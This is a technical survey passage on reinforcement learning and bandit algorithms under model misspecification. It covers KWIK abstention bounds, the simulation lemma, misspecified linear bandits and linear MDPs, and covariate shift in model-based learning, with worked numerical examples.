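In d dimensions, the number of abstentions can be exponential in d. The adversary can use an exponentially large set of unit vectors in which any two have a dot product between −1/4 and 1/4. It presents them one by one and reveals 0 after each abstention. When it presents a new vector v, the target could be either 4ε or −4ε on v and 0 on all the others. Both targets are within ε of a linear function, because the weight vector 4εv or −4εv gives the target value on v and values of at most ε in size on the others. No prediction is within 3ε of both possible values on v, so the learner must abstain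 on every vector in the set.

Choosing the sign of each coordinate at random shows that such a set can contain e^(d/64) vectors, which is more than six million for d = 1,000. If the target were exactly linear and there were no noise, the learner would abstain at most 1,000 times, since it can work out the answer for any input that is a linear combination of earlier ones. For a tolerance of Cε, the exponent is about d/(4C²), so this argument gives only a weak bound as C approaches √d. *Misspecified $Q$-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reports that in linear bandits, where an agent repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward, the agent also needs exponentially many rounds if it aims for a loss of order ε.

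The difficulty with linear functions matters because there are few alternatives. *reliable prediction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that proofs of KWIK learnability are hard to find for classes richer than linear predictors or a few experts.

### "I don't know" as a reason to explore

A KWIK learner only predicts, so an agent built on it also needs a rule for handling state–action pairs where the learner outputs ⊥. The usual rule comes from the R-max algorithm. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) explains that any KWIK learner of the environment's dynamics can serve as the core of an agent that R-max drives toward those pairs.

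*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes the template. The agent builds an auxiliary model of the world that uses the learned transitions and rewards where the agent has enough data, and assigns the maximum reward everywhere else. The agent then follows the optimal policy for this model. Either the policy stays among familiar states and earns nearly as much as possible, or it reaches an unfamiliar state and collects data there. The learner can abstain only a limited number of times, so the second outcome must eventually stop.

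The agent's final performance depends on how errors in the model cause errors in value. The simulation lemma describes this relationship.

Suppose an episode lasts N steps, rewards are never negative, and the total reward for an episode is at most 1. The model's rewards are exact, and its transition probabilities are within η of the true ones, in variation distance, for every state and action. For a fixed policy, we can replace the true transitions with the model's one step at a time. The expected reward for the rest of the episode is between 0 and 1 from any state, so each replacement changes the expected total by at most η. After N replacements, the model's value for the policy is within Nη of the true value.

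The model's error can grow with N nearly as fast as the lemma allows. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.003 at each step, after which the episode is worth nothing, but never does in the model. Over 50 steps, the true chance of a breakdown is about 14%, and the lemma allows an error of 15%.

Planning can double the error, because the model may undervalue the best policy by Nη and overvalue the policy the agent picks by Nη, so the agent can lose up to 2Nη. Kandemir's course slides, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the same two-sided argument for a model whose predicted rewards are off by at most ε, where the loss is at most 2ε per step. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε for γ = 0.99. Overvaluation is also a practical concern, because a planner searches for the policy that looks best and so favors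 policies the model overvalues. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) cites several works in which optimal planning in a learned model exploits the model's inaccuracies.

### The error that remains

An agnostic KWIK learner makes η at most α + Cε wherever it predicts. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy reaches an unknown pair during an episode. The auxiliary model is optimistic about those pairs, so it undervalues the best policy by at most N(α + Cε). It overvalues the agent's own policy by at most N(α + Cε) + p, since the promised rewards matter only if the agent gets to them. Together these give

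true value ≥ best possible value − 2N(α + Cε) − p.

For any small number β, the agent is within 2N(α + Cε) + β of optimal in every episode where p is at most β. In every other episode, it has a chance of more than β of visiting an unknown pair, which uses up one of the learner's B permitted abstentions. There can therefore be only about B/β such episodes, plus a correction in case the agent visits unknown pairs less often than expected.

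With more data, the agent can reduce 2Nα and β but not 2NCε. With C = 3, as for the finite classes above, and a misspecification error of ε = 0.001, this permanent loss is at most 0.06 of the maximum total reward in episodes of 10 steps and at most 0.3 in episodes of 50 steps. From 167 steps on, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The guarantee degrades gracefully in ε, but because ε is multiplied by 2NC, a class that looks very accurate on single steps may not be accurate enough.

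A richer class can lower ε, but it needs more data. Modi and colleagues study this trade-off in a setting where every episode has its own MDP, for instance one for each patient, and similar patients have similar MDPs. Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, groups similar patients and learns one model per group. The misspecification is deliberate, since no single model is exactly right for a whole group. They choose groups small enough that differences within a group take up half of the permitted error in the transition probabilities, leaving the other half for sampling error. But if d numbers describe a patient, the number of groups grows like 1/rᵈ as their radius r shrinks. Modi and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of suboptimal episodes must grow in proportion to the number of groups.

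### A model that is wrong in only a few places

Uniform error poorly describes a simulator that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, instead counts the state–action pairs where the simulator is wrong. The agent's goal is to use the simulator to find a good policy with few real episodes, regardless of the number of states.

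Without further assumptions, this is impossible even when a single pair is wrong. Jiang illustrates this with a grid in which a wall with one gate separates the agent from a reward. An episode ends if the agent runs into the wall. A simulator that shows a solid wall is wrong about only one pair, but the agent can't use it to locate the gate and has to test the wall piece by piece, as it would without a simulator.

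The formal proof uses a subtler error. The agent picks one of A actions, each leading to its own state. The chance of a reward is 1/2 from every one of these states except one, where it is 1/2 + β. The simulator puts all of them at 1/2. Finding the better action takes on the order of A/β² real episodes, just as it would without a simulator. With 1,000 actions and β = 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 episodes. The simulation lemma still holds here, since the uniform error is β and an agent that trusts the simulator loses at most β. The agent needs so many episodes only to do better than the simulator's own error, as with the linear functions above.

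A simulator that shows a gate in the wrong place is no better, because the agent tries the gate, hits the wall, corrects the simulator, and is left with a solid wall again. Jiang therefore requires the simulator to be "always optimistic": after any subset of its wrong state-action pairs is corrected, its best policy must still appear at least as good as the best policy in reality. An agnostic version drops this requirement. The agent then competes with the lowest optimal value among all the partly corrected simulators, so a small violation of optimism lowers this benchmark only slightly.

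Jiang's first algorithm, Model Repair, works as follows. Let β now be the loss that the agent is willing to accept.

1. Compute the best policy in the current simulator and run it in the real environment.
2. If the real reward is nearly what the simulator predicted, stop and return the policy.
3. Otherwise, keep running the policy and record the next state after each state–action pair.
4. As soon as some pair has enough records, replace the simulator's transition probabilities for it with the observed frequencies, and start again.

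The proof that the algorithm stops uses a finer version of the simulation lemma, which weights the error at each state-action pair by how often the policy visits it. If the algorithm doesn't stop, the simulator has overestimated the policy's value by at least 3β/5. Small errors elsewhere account for at most β/2 of this, so the policy must make an average of at least β/10 visits per episode to wrong pairs that the agent has not yet corrected. With w wrong pairs, the number of real episodes is at most of order w(w + ln(1/δ))N⁴/β³, up to logarithmic factors, a bound that does not include the number of states or actions.

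However, Model Repair counts a pair as wrong if its transition probabilities are off by more than β/(10N²), which is only 0.000004 for 50 steps and β = 0.1. A simulator with an error of 0.001 everywhere would be wrong at every pair, even though the simulation lemma limits the loss from planning with it to 0.1. Jiang relaxes the definition by counting only errors that change the expected future reward under the relevant value functions, but the result is still mainly about a few large errors. Jiang also acknowledges that having many states and few wrong pairs may be unrealistic.

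Other work gives the agent several simulators. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, Cutler, Walsh and How pass value estimates from crude, easy-to-run simulators to more accurate ones, as starting points for KWIK-based agents. Jiang points out that their bounds grow with the number of states because they measure a simulator by its worst error over all states and actions. In *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) mix several inaccurate simulators, with weights that depend on the state. The mixture can approximate the real environment better than any of the simulators in it.

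### Asking instead of exploring

When an R-max agent outputs ⊥ because it does not know what an action will do, the auxiliary model gives that action the highest possible value, even if the action is driving off a ledge. A cautious agent would ask someone instead. *reliable prediction* describes a learner of this sort with 100 experts. If all the experts that have done well so far give nearly the same answer, the learner outputs it. Otherwise, it asks a human and scores the experts against the human's answer.

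The accuracy guarantee still holds for such an agent, since it concerns the predictions and not how the agent uses them. The limit on abstentions also limits the number of queries, but only if each query reveals the label for the input that prompted it. Suppose the learner does not know what would happen if the agent turned left, so the agent hands control to a mentor, who turns right. The learner gets a label for turning right but not for turning left. It may answer ⊥ again the next time the agent considers turning left, and the KWIK bound does not limit how often this happens. This problem does not arise if the mentor describes what turning left would do, or if the learner predicts which action the mentor would choose rather than the action's effects, because each query then reveals the missing label.

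The guarantee of near-optimal reward does not carry over, because it depends on the agent visiting whatever it doesn't know. An agent can instead give unknown pairs the value 0 and plan around them. By the simulation lemma, its value is then at least that of the best policy confined to known pairs, minus 2N(α + Cε). This bound may be far below the true optimum. Jiang's second algorithm, Model Penalize, similarly ends the simulated episode at any pair it has found to be wrong. This suits simulators that can't be edited, and the number of real episodes grows with N² instead of N⁴. But if the only gate in the wall is a wrong pair, the algorithm in effect blocks it, and the guaranteed value can fall to zero. The algorithm also discovers a wrong pair only by visiting it many times, so it is unsuitable when a single visit would be disastrous.

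The misspecification term matters more to a cautious agent than to one that seeks reward. If a disaster has value 1 and everything else has value 0, a policy's value is its probability of causing a disaster. With C = 3, ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the simulation lemma's error bound is 0.15 even when α is zero. A plan with no chance of disaster in the model could therefore have a 15% chance in the true environment, and the learner would never have to abstain. Lowering the bound to 1% would require an ε of at most about 1/15,000.

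## Regret when every prediction may be slightly wrong

In the previous section, linear functions could force the learner to abstain exponentially many times because it had to be accurate to within 3ε. If errors of about ε√d are allowed instead, where d is the number of features, the learner needs only a moderate number of abstentions. The same factor of √d appears in the regret of agents that choose actions with a linear model.

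As before, ε is the uniform error, meaning that for some weight vector θ, the target f satisfies |f(x) − θ·x| ≤ ε on every input x.

### How a linear learner decides what it knows

The KWIK algorithm in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* covers the realizable case, where f(x) = θ·x exactly and each label carries zero-mean noise. Assume that θ and all inputs have length at most 1. The learner stores a matrix Q, the inverse of I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the inputs on which it has abstained. For each new input x, it does the following:

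1. Compute the vector Qx.
2. If the length of Qx is below a threshold τ₀, predict with a least-squares fit to the stored labels.
3. Otherwise abstain, observe the label, and update Q and the fit.

The vector Qx is short when the stored inputs cover the direction of x. For example, after m questions about the same unit vector x, Qx has length 1/(m+1).

The diagonal entries of Q initially sum to d, and their sum stays positive. Each abstention lowers the sum by at least τ₀²/2, so there are fewer than 2d/τ₀² abstentions.

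The test works because the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the stored labels, in which label i has weight aᵢ = xᵀQxᵢ. The squares of these weights add up to at most xᵀQx. If the noise has standard deviation 1, it therefore moves the prediction by a standard deviation of at most

w(x) = √(xᵀQx).

The width of the confidence interval around the prediction is a multiple of w(x). Since w(x)² is at most the length of Qx, the interval is narrow when Qx is short.

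This controls the width rather indirectly. To guarantee a width of 0.1, the learner needs τ₀ = 0.01, which for d = 100 allows up to 2,000,000 abstentions. Later algorithms compare w(x) itself with a threshold τ. Each abstention then multiplies the determinant of Q⁻¹ by at least 1 + τ², and after m abstentions the determinant is at most (1 + m/d)ᵈ. For d = 100 and τ = 0.1, these two bounds limit m to about 65,000.

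### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Now let f differ from θ·x by up to ε. Each stored label is θ·xᵢ + eᵢ plus noise, with |eᵢ| ≤ ε, and the errors eᵢ shift the prediction at x by Σ aᵢeᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|Σ aᵢeᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |aᵢ| ≤ ε√m · √(Σ aᵢ²) ≤ ε√m · w(x).

The noise contributes only about w(x), because independent errors mostly cancel. The errors eᵢ are fixed by the environment, so they can all push the prediction in the same direction, and asking the same questions again gives the same errors.

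Q depends only on the inputs, so this shift does not change the width, which would be just as narrow if the labels were random numbers.

Suppose d = 100 and ε = 0.01, and the learner has asked 10,000 times about each of the 100 inputs that have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If every average label is 0.01 too high, every fitted weight is also 0.01 too high. On the input whose features all equal 0.1, these errors add up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d, but the width is 0.01. With a million questions about each of the 100 inputs, the width would fall to 0.001 and the error would still be 0.1.

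### Promising less or asking more

The simplest repair is to keep the test and accept a looser tolerance. A learner that predicts only when w(x) < τ stores at most m labels, so the shift is at most ε√m·τ. By the determinant bound, this is roughly ε√(d ln(1+m/d)), or about 0.26 for d = 100, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. The limit on the number of questions is the same as in the realizable case, because the test uses only the inputs. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to ε, with a constant C of about √d times a logarithmic factor.

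If the learner knows ε, it can instead widen the interval by ε Σ|aᵢ|, the largest shift that the errors could cause, and abstain until the whole interval fits within the tolerance α. This keeps the original tolerance but requires more questions. Let b be the shift of order ε√d from the previous paragraph. If we treat the logarithm in b as a constant, the bound on the number of questions rises by a factor of about (α/(α−b))². With b = 0.3, the bound is about four times as large for a tolerance of 0.6, and this argument gives no bound for tolerances of 0.3 or less.

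In the example with 100 features, a learner with a stricter tolerance has to ask about the last input directly, because further questions about single features never bring that input's extra term below 0.1. The construction in the previous section shows that exponentially many inputs can each need their own questions.

### Choosing actions with a linear model

In a linear bandit, each action has a known vector of d features, and the agent sees a noisy reward for the action it takes. Regret is measured against a policy that always takes the best action. In a contextual bandit, the available actions change from round to round. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted reward plus a multiple of w(x).

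*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives an example in which LinUCB fails badly. There are two features, and the true weights are (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the run, only one action is available per round, alternating between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). Under the true weights, their rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2, but misspecification makes them −ε/2 and ε/2. The fitted weights therefore approach (−1/2, 1/2), the negative of the true weights.

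In the second half, the agent chooses between (2, 1), worth 1/2, and (0, 0), worth 0. The fit predicts −1/2 for (2, 1), and the interval around that prediction is narrow by now, so LinUCB takes (0, 0). The reward for (0, 0) carries no information about the weights, so the fit never changes and LinUCB keeps taking (0, 0) until the end. With ε = 0.01 and 100 million rounds, it loses 1/2 in each of the last 50 million rounds.

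Lattimore and colleagues fix LinUCB by adding ε Σ|aᵢ| to the upper confidence bound. This gives regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors, but the agent must know ε.

If the set of actions is fixed, another algorithm, phased elimination, works without knowing ε:

1. Choose a small group of actions, and decide how to divide m trials among them, so that w(x) is small for every action still under consideration.
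2. Run the trials and fit a linear model to the rewards.
3. Discard every action whose predicted reward is well below the highest.
4. Double m and start again with the actions that remain.

The first step relies on the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from experimental design, which implies that m trials can be divided among the actions so that w(x)² is at most about d/m for every action. The shift from misspecification is then at most about ε√m × √(d/m) = ε√d. More data does not reduce this bound, because m cancels. With k actions, the regret is of order √(dT ln(kT)) + ε√d·T ln T.

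Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms of the bound d√T + ε√d·T are 100√T and 0.1T when d = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Rounds T | d√T | ε√d·T | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.11 |

The linear term overtakes the other term at T = d/ε², or 1,000,000 rounds. Until then, most of the bound is regret from ordinary learning. After that, the bound on loss per round levels off at about 0.1, ten times the model's error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing at 10,000 rounds, even with a perfect model.

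### Whether the factor of √d is necessary

Interest in this factor began with a negative result in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's example, an agent descends a binary tree with N levels by going left or right at each state. Exactly one state at the bottom gives a reward of 1. The agent knows the tree but not which state gives the reward, so it has to try the bottom states one by one.

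Du and colleagues give each state a random unit vector as its features. The vectors are nearly orthogonal, like those in the previous section, so a linear model whose weights equal the rewarding state's vector is accurate to within ε everywhere. But the features contain no information about where the reward is, and finding it takes on the order of min(2ᴺ, e^(dε²/16)) episodes.

For the second expression to reach 2ᴺ in a tree with 20 levels, ε√d must be about 15, which requires 2.2 million features when ε = 0.01. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is only 0.0006, so the bound is trivial. Du and colleagues have in mind large neural networks, which can have very many features.

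Lattimore and colleagues work out which accuracies are affordable. They let the learner query actions without noise and ask how many queries it needs to find an action within β of the best. For any set of features, 4d ln ln d + 16 queries are enough if β exceeds 2ε(1+√(2d)). With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this means at most 627 queries for an accuracy of about 0.30, even if there are billions of actions. For finer accuracies, there are sets of features that require at least

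½ · exp( ((d−1)/8) · (ε/β)² )

queries. With 1,000 features, an accuracy of 2ε can take 18 trillion queries, while fewer than 8,000 are enough for an accuracy of about 92ε. With 100 features the contrast is much milder. The formula gives only 11 queries for an accuracy of 2ε, and about 118,000 for an accuracy barely above ε.

A similar argument shows that if the number of actions k is more than twice the number of rounds, some problem forces a regret of at least ε√((d−1)/(8 ln k)) per round. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, but those factors matter at moderate sizes. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and two million actions, the lower bound is about 0.009 per round, compared with 0.1 for ε√d. The proofs therefore don't settle whether an agent with 100 features must lose ten times the model's error per round.

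Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain the two results by asking how well meaningless features can fit the rewards. With d features and k actions, the random construction reaches an error of ε when ε√d is at least √(8 ln k). For 100 features and a million actions, the guaranteed error is about 1.05, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 is far below that, which suggests that the features are informative. The same error with many more features would be much weaker evidence.

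The factor of √d also depends on how the inputs are chosen. Lattimore and colleagues note that in ordinary supervised learning, where training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², so the dimension does not multiply ε. A bandit agent instead seeks out the action with the highest prediction, which may be where the errors have added up.

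### When one action is clearly best

The linear term can disappear if the best action beats every other by a clear margin. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all rounds, between the best available action and any worse one. A model whose errors are small compared with Δ can still rank the best action first.

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm, DS-OFUL, that makes this work by discarding most of the data. It chooses actions as LinUCB does but updates its fit only when w(x) is at least τ. This is the same test as in KWIK, except that the agent acts in every round and ignores rewards from directions it has already learned.

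The number of stored rewards is then at most of order d/τ², up to a logarithm, so the shift from misspecification stays at about ε√d however long the run lasts. With τ of order Δ/√d and ε below order Δ/√d, the loss in any round that the algorithm ignores is less than Δ. Every suboptimal action loses at least Δ, so the loss in those rounds is zero. All the regret therefore comes from the stored rounds, and with high probability it is at most of order d²/Δ, regardless of T.

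The constants in this theorem make its condition very restrictive. For d = 100, a gap Δ of 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and a failure probability of 5%, ε must be below about 0.00016, whereas Δ/√d is 0.1.

The algorithm does better in experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 10,000 rounds on synthetic data with 16 features, ε = 0.02 and a gap Δ of about 0.18, so Δ/√d was about 0.05. The table gives averages over eight runs.

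| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, all data | 405 | 4.9 |
| LinUCB with the wider interval of Lattimore and colleagues | 433 | 1.8 |
| DS-OFUL, τ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, τ = 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

Discarding data helped at τ = 0.05, but τ = 0.13 left too little data to learn from. Setting τ well requires knowing the gap Δ. SupLinUCB, an older algorithm that uses a series of thresholds, can be run without knowing the gap, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its regret also stays bounded when ε is below order Δ/√d. However, it has more regret early on.

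In a second experiment, the agent picked the cat from pairs of cat and dog images, with each image described by 512 features from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues controlled ε by keeping only images that a linear model fitted to within that error. SupLinUCB's regret leveled off for ε up to 0.1, although Δ/√d is only 0.044 here, and performance was clearly worse at ε = 0.5. The selection of images was favorable, since ε = 0.1 left only about a quarter of the original 25,000.

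If ε is larger than order Δ√(ln k/d), some problems force the agent to lose Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions. By then, the agent could have learned about each action separately, without a linear model.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) replaces the uniform error bound with one that may grow as actions get worse. The error for an action can be at most ρ times its shortfall from the best action, plus ε. With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0, the model may be off by 0.05 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, but it must be exact at the best action. When ε = 0, and under some further assumptions, the regret bound has no term linear in T. The error condition suits a model fitted carefully around good actions and roughly elsewhere, but it poorly describes a model whose errors are largest near the best actions.

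### When ε is unknown

The repaired version of LinUCB needs ε as an input, and in practice nobody knows it. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, point out that estimating ε appears to require knowing the true average reward of every action, including those the agent never takes. This makes it difficult to start with a small guess for ε and double it whenever the data contradict it.

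Their algorithm runs several copies of a bandit algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of ε, instead of estimating ε. Each copy uses regression to predict the loss of each action, then picks an action at random, with lower probabilities for actions that look worse. Copies tuned to a larger ε explore more cautiously. A master algorithm chooses which copy to follow and shifts probability towards those with lower observed losses. The regret is of order d√T ln T + ε√d·T, so not knowing ε increases it by at most a logarithmic factor. In this bound, ε can be a root-mean-square error over the rounds that actually occur, which is never larger than the uniform error.

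*Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) explains why SupLinUCB also adapts to ε. It starts from a simple rule called EXPL3, under which the agent tries the most uncertain action if w(x) exceeds a threshold for some available action, and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. The threshold should be about ε. If it is much higher, the agent stops exploring too early and ends up with a worse policy than the model allows. If it is much lower, the agent keeps exploring after the model's error has made further precision useless. For ε = 0.01, exploration takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 rounds, but a threshold of 0.001 would extend this to a million.

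SupLinUCB in effect runs this rule with thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each level removes only the actions that are clearly bad at its own precision and passes the rest to the next level. Levels with a threshold far below ε still explore too much, but the actions left by then are nearly equally good, so the extra exploration adds little regret.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) takes the more cautious approach of monitoring results. The agent uses its reward model until there is evidence that misspecification is increasing its regret, then returns to a good safe policy. The guarantee weakens gradually as an average measure of the error grows. Because the agent learns of the problem from its losses, this approach only suits settings where some losses are acceptable.

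Other work allows the rewards to change adversarially. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) first assumes a known ε and then removes that assumption, which adds logarithmic factors to the bound.

More recent papers use misspecification as a tool in proofs about other problems. In *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025), the agent replaces an unknown distribution of contexts with a sample of N contexts. This simplification introduces an error of order √(d/N), up to logarithms, so the agent uses a bandit algorithm that tolerates misspecification. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) does something similar for contexts that depend on earlier ones, using the phased elimination of Lattimore and colleagues. If the rewards are also nonlinear by up to ε, that error adds to the one from the simplification.

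### Linear Markov decision processes

The bandit results extend to agents whose actions affect later states, but the length of the episode then multiplies the error. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies linear MDPs, in which the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear in d known features of the state and action. The expected future reward of every policy is therefore also linear in these features, even with infinitely many states.

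The LSVI-UCB algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it fits a linear function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds a multiple of w(x) to encourage exploration. In the realizable case, its regret over T steps, in episodes of N steps, is of order √(d³N³T). If the transition probabilities are only within ε of linear in variation distance, and the rewards are only within ε of linear, the regret grows by a term of order εdNT.

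Vial and colleagues reduce the factor d in this term to √d, and their algorithm does not require ε as an input. The permanent loss is then of order √d·N²ε per episode. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the loss as a fraction of the largest possible reward is √d·Nε. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and episodes of ten steps, this fraction is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Limiting the loss to 10% of that maximum would require an ε of 0.001, or 0.0001 under the bound of Jin and colleagues.

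Vial and colleagues also let the user choose an error tolerance. The algorithm stops storing data once its widths are small enough for that tolerance, so its memory stays bounded. The permanent loss depends on the larger of the tolerance and ε.

These positive results depend on how one measures the error in the transitions. Jin and colleagues require the whole distribution over next states to be close to linear. Du and colleagues prove that if each probability only has to be within ε of linear, the agent may again need exponentially many episodes. With a million possible next states, most of the probabilities are tiny, so a model can estimate every one to within 0.01 and still mispredict where the agent will end up.

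A large gap Δ between actions helps here too. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, with high probability, regret stays bounded over any number of episodes if ε is below order Δ/(√d·N²). For d = 100, N = 10 and Δ = 1, this threshold is about 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

The linear term remains even when the agent has no need to explore. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) considers problems in which the only unknown randomness comes from influences that the agent's actions do not affect. The agent can learn about these whatever it does, so it can always take the action that currently looks best. If the value functions are not exactly linear, the regret bound still includes a term proportional to the number of episodes.

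## When the error is small only on average

The regret bounds for linear models assume the model is nearly right on every input. Training makes the error small only on average over the distribution D that produced the data. An agent that acts on the model also changes which inputs occur.

Let ε² be the average squared error of a hypothesis h under D, and let D′ be the distribution of inputs under the agent's new policy. If no input is more than R times as likely under D′ as under D, each input's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of R, so

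average of (h(x) − f(x))² under D′ ≤ R · ε².

Suppose a model is off by 1 on one input in 10,000 and exact elsewhere, so its average squared error is 0.0001. Under a policy that visits the badly modeled inputs 100 times as often, the average rises to 0.01. Under a policy that visits them on every step, it rises to 1.

A bound on the average error is weak for rare catastrophic inputs. If the average squared error under D is at most ε² and the dangerous inputs have total probability p, the average squared error on those inputs is only guaranteed to be at most ε²/p. With ε² = 0.0001 and p = 0.0001, this limit is 1, so the model can be completely wrong about all of them. It takes about 30,000 random test inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous input.

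### Collecting data from the agent's own policy

In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) study this problem for agents that learn a transition model and then plan with it. Here ε is the variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, averaged over an exploration distribution that determines the state–action pairs at which the agent collects data.

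The simplest method, which they call Batch, collects all its data from the exploration distribution, fits the best model in the class, and plans once. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, with a discount factor of γ. Apart from planning and sampling errors, the new policy's total cost exceeds that of any reference policy by at most

(R_new + R_ref) · γ/(1−γ)² · ε.

R_new is the largest ratio, over all state–action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to that pair's probability under the exploration distribution. R_ref is the same ratio for the reference policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.18 if both ratios are 1. If R_new is 100 and R_ref is still 1, the bound is 9.09, which is of little use because the total cost can never exceed 10.

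Ross and Bagnell show that this bound is tight. R_new is unknown before planning and tends to be large, because the planner exploits the model's errors where data are scarce. Uniform exploration bounds both factors, but only by the number of state–action pairs.

Their alternative adapts DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from imitation learning:

1. Plan with the current model to get a policy.
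2. Collect new transitions from the real system, half from the exploration distribution and half by running that policy.
3. Add them to all the earlier data, refit the model, and return to step 1.
4. After the last round, choose the policy with the lowest real cost, or pick one of the policies at random for each run.

The bound then no longer depends on R_new. It becomes 2R_ref · γ/(1−γ)² · ε, plus terms for planning error and for the learning algorithm's average regret, which shrinks with more rounds. In each round, the loss depends on the model's error where the agent's policy goes plus its error where the reference policy goes. The error where the reference policy goes is at most R_ref times the error on the exploration distribution. Since half the data come from the agent's policy and half from the exploration distribution, the sum is at most 2R_ref times the average error on the data.

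However, ε is now measured on the pooled data, which includes any strange states the early policies reached, so it may be much larger than under the exploration distribution alone. The theorem therefore guarantees that either the agent finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the pooled data well. In the second case the designer at least learns that the class is inadequate, whereas Batch can fit its data well and still produce a bad policy.

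The exploration distribution still matters through R_ref. An agent cannot be expected to match a policy that spends its time where the agent has hardly any data, so the exploration data should resemble what a good policy would encounter. Human demonstrations or a desired trajectory can supply such data. Ross and Bagnell also insist on keeping the two halves of the data equal. If exploration data became a small fraction of the total, the model could fit it poorly and still fit well overall, and the agent could end up with a mediocre policy. They contrast their method with Szita and Szepesvári's agnostic version of R-max, which requires ε as an input and a number of samples exponential in the complexity of the class.

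Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls, using linear models. The first task was hovering with added noise and, in one version, a one-step delay in the controls. No model in the class can represent the delay, because it makes the next state depend on more than the current one. They collected 100 transitions per round with each method, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions, and each test flight lasted 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

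The experiments used three exploration distributions: the desired trajectory with noise, an expert controller, and the expert controller with noise. DAgger learned to hover well with all three, while Batch did so with only one in each version of the task. DAgger eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation accurate only near the hover position. The second task was to fly four circles with the nose pointing at the center, using 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. DAgger again did well with every exploration distribution, and Batch did not.

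The guarantee also depends on the planner. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that DAgger may perform poorly with a suboptimal planner, and points out that planners are rarely near-optimal in complex problems.

DAgger has a more basic drawback when some inputs are catastrophic. If the model is wrong about a dangerous region, DAgger corrects it by sending the agent there, which is acceptable when the helicopter is only simulated. Even after training, the guarantee covers only average cost, so with a gap of 0.18, an accident with a discounted cost of 1 could still be 18 percentage points more likely.

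### How least squares concentrates its errors

Sometimes the class contains a hypothesis that is close to the truth everywhere, but minimizing average error selects a different one. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies this case under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In this paper, ε is again the uniform error of the best hypothesis.

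Suppose ε = 0.01 and the class contains two hypotheses. *Spread* is off by 0.01 on every input. *Concentrated* is exact on 99% of the data and off by slightly less than 0.1 on the remaining 1%. The average squared error is 0.0001 for *Spread* and slightly less for *Concentrated*, so with enough data least squares picks *Concentrated*. If the agent's policy then always leads it to inputs in that 1%, the average squared error of *Concentrated* rises to almost 0.01, which is Rε² with R = 100, while that of *Spread* would still be 0.0001.

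The same construction works for smaller regions with larger errors. *Concentrated* could be off by almost 0.5 on 0.04% of the data and still win. The training error would not reveal this, and collecting more data from the same distribution would not help.

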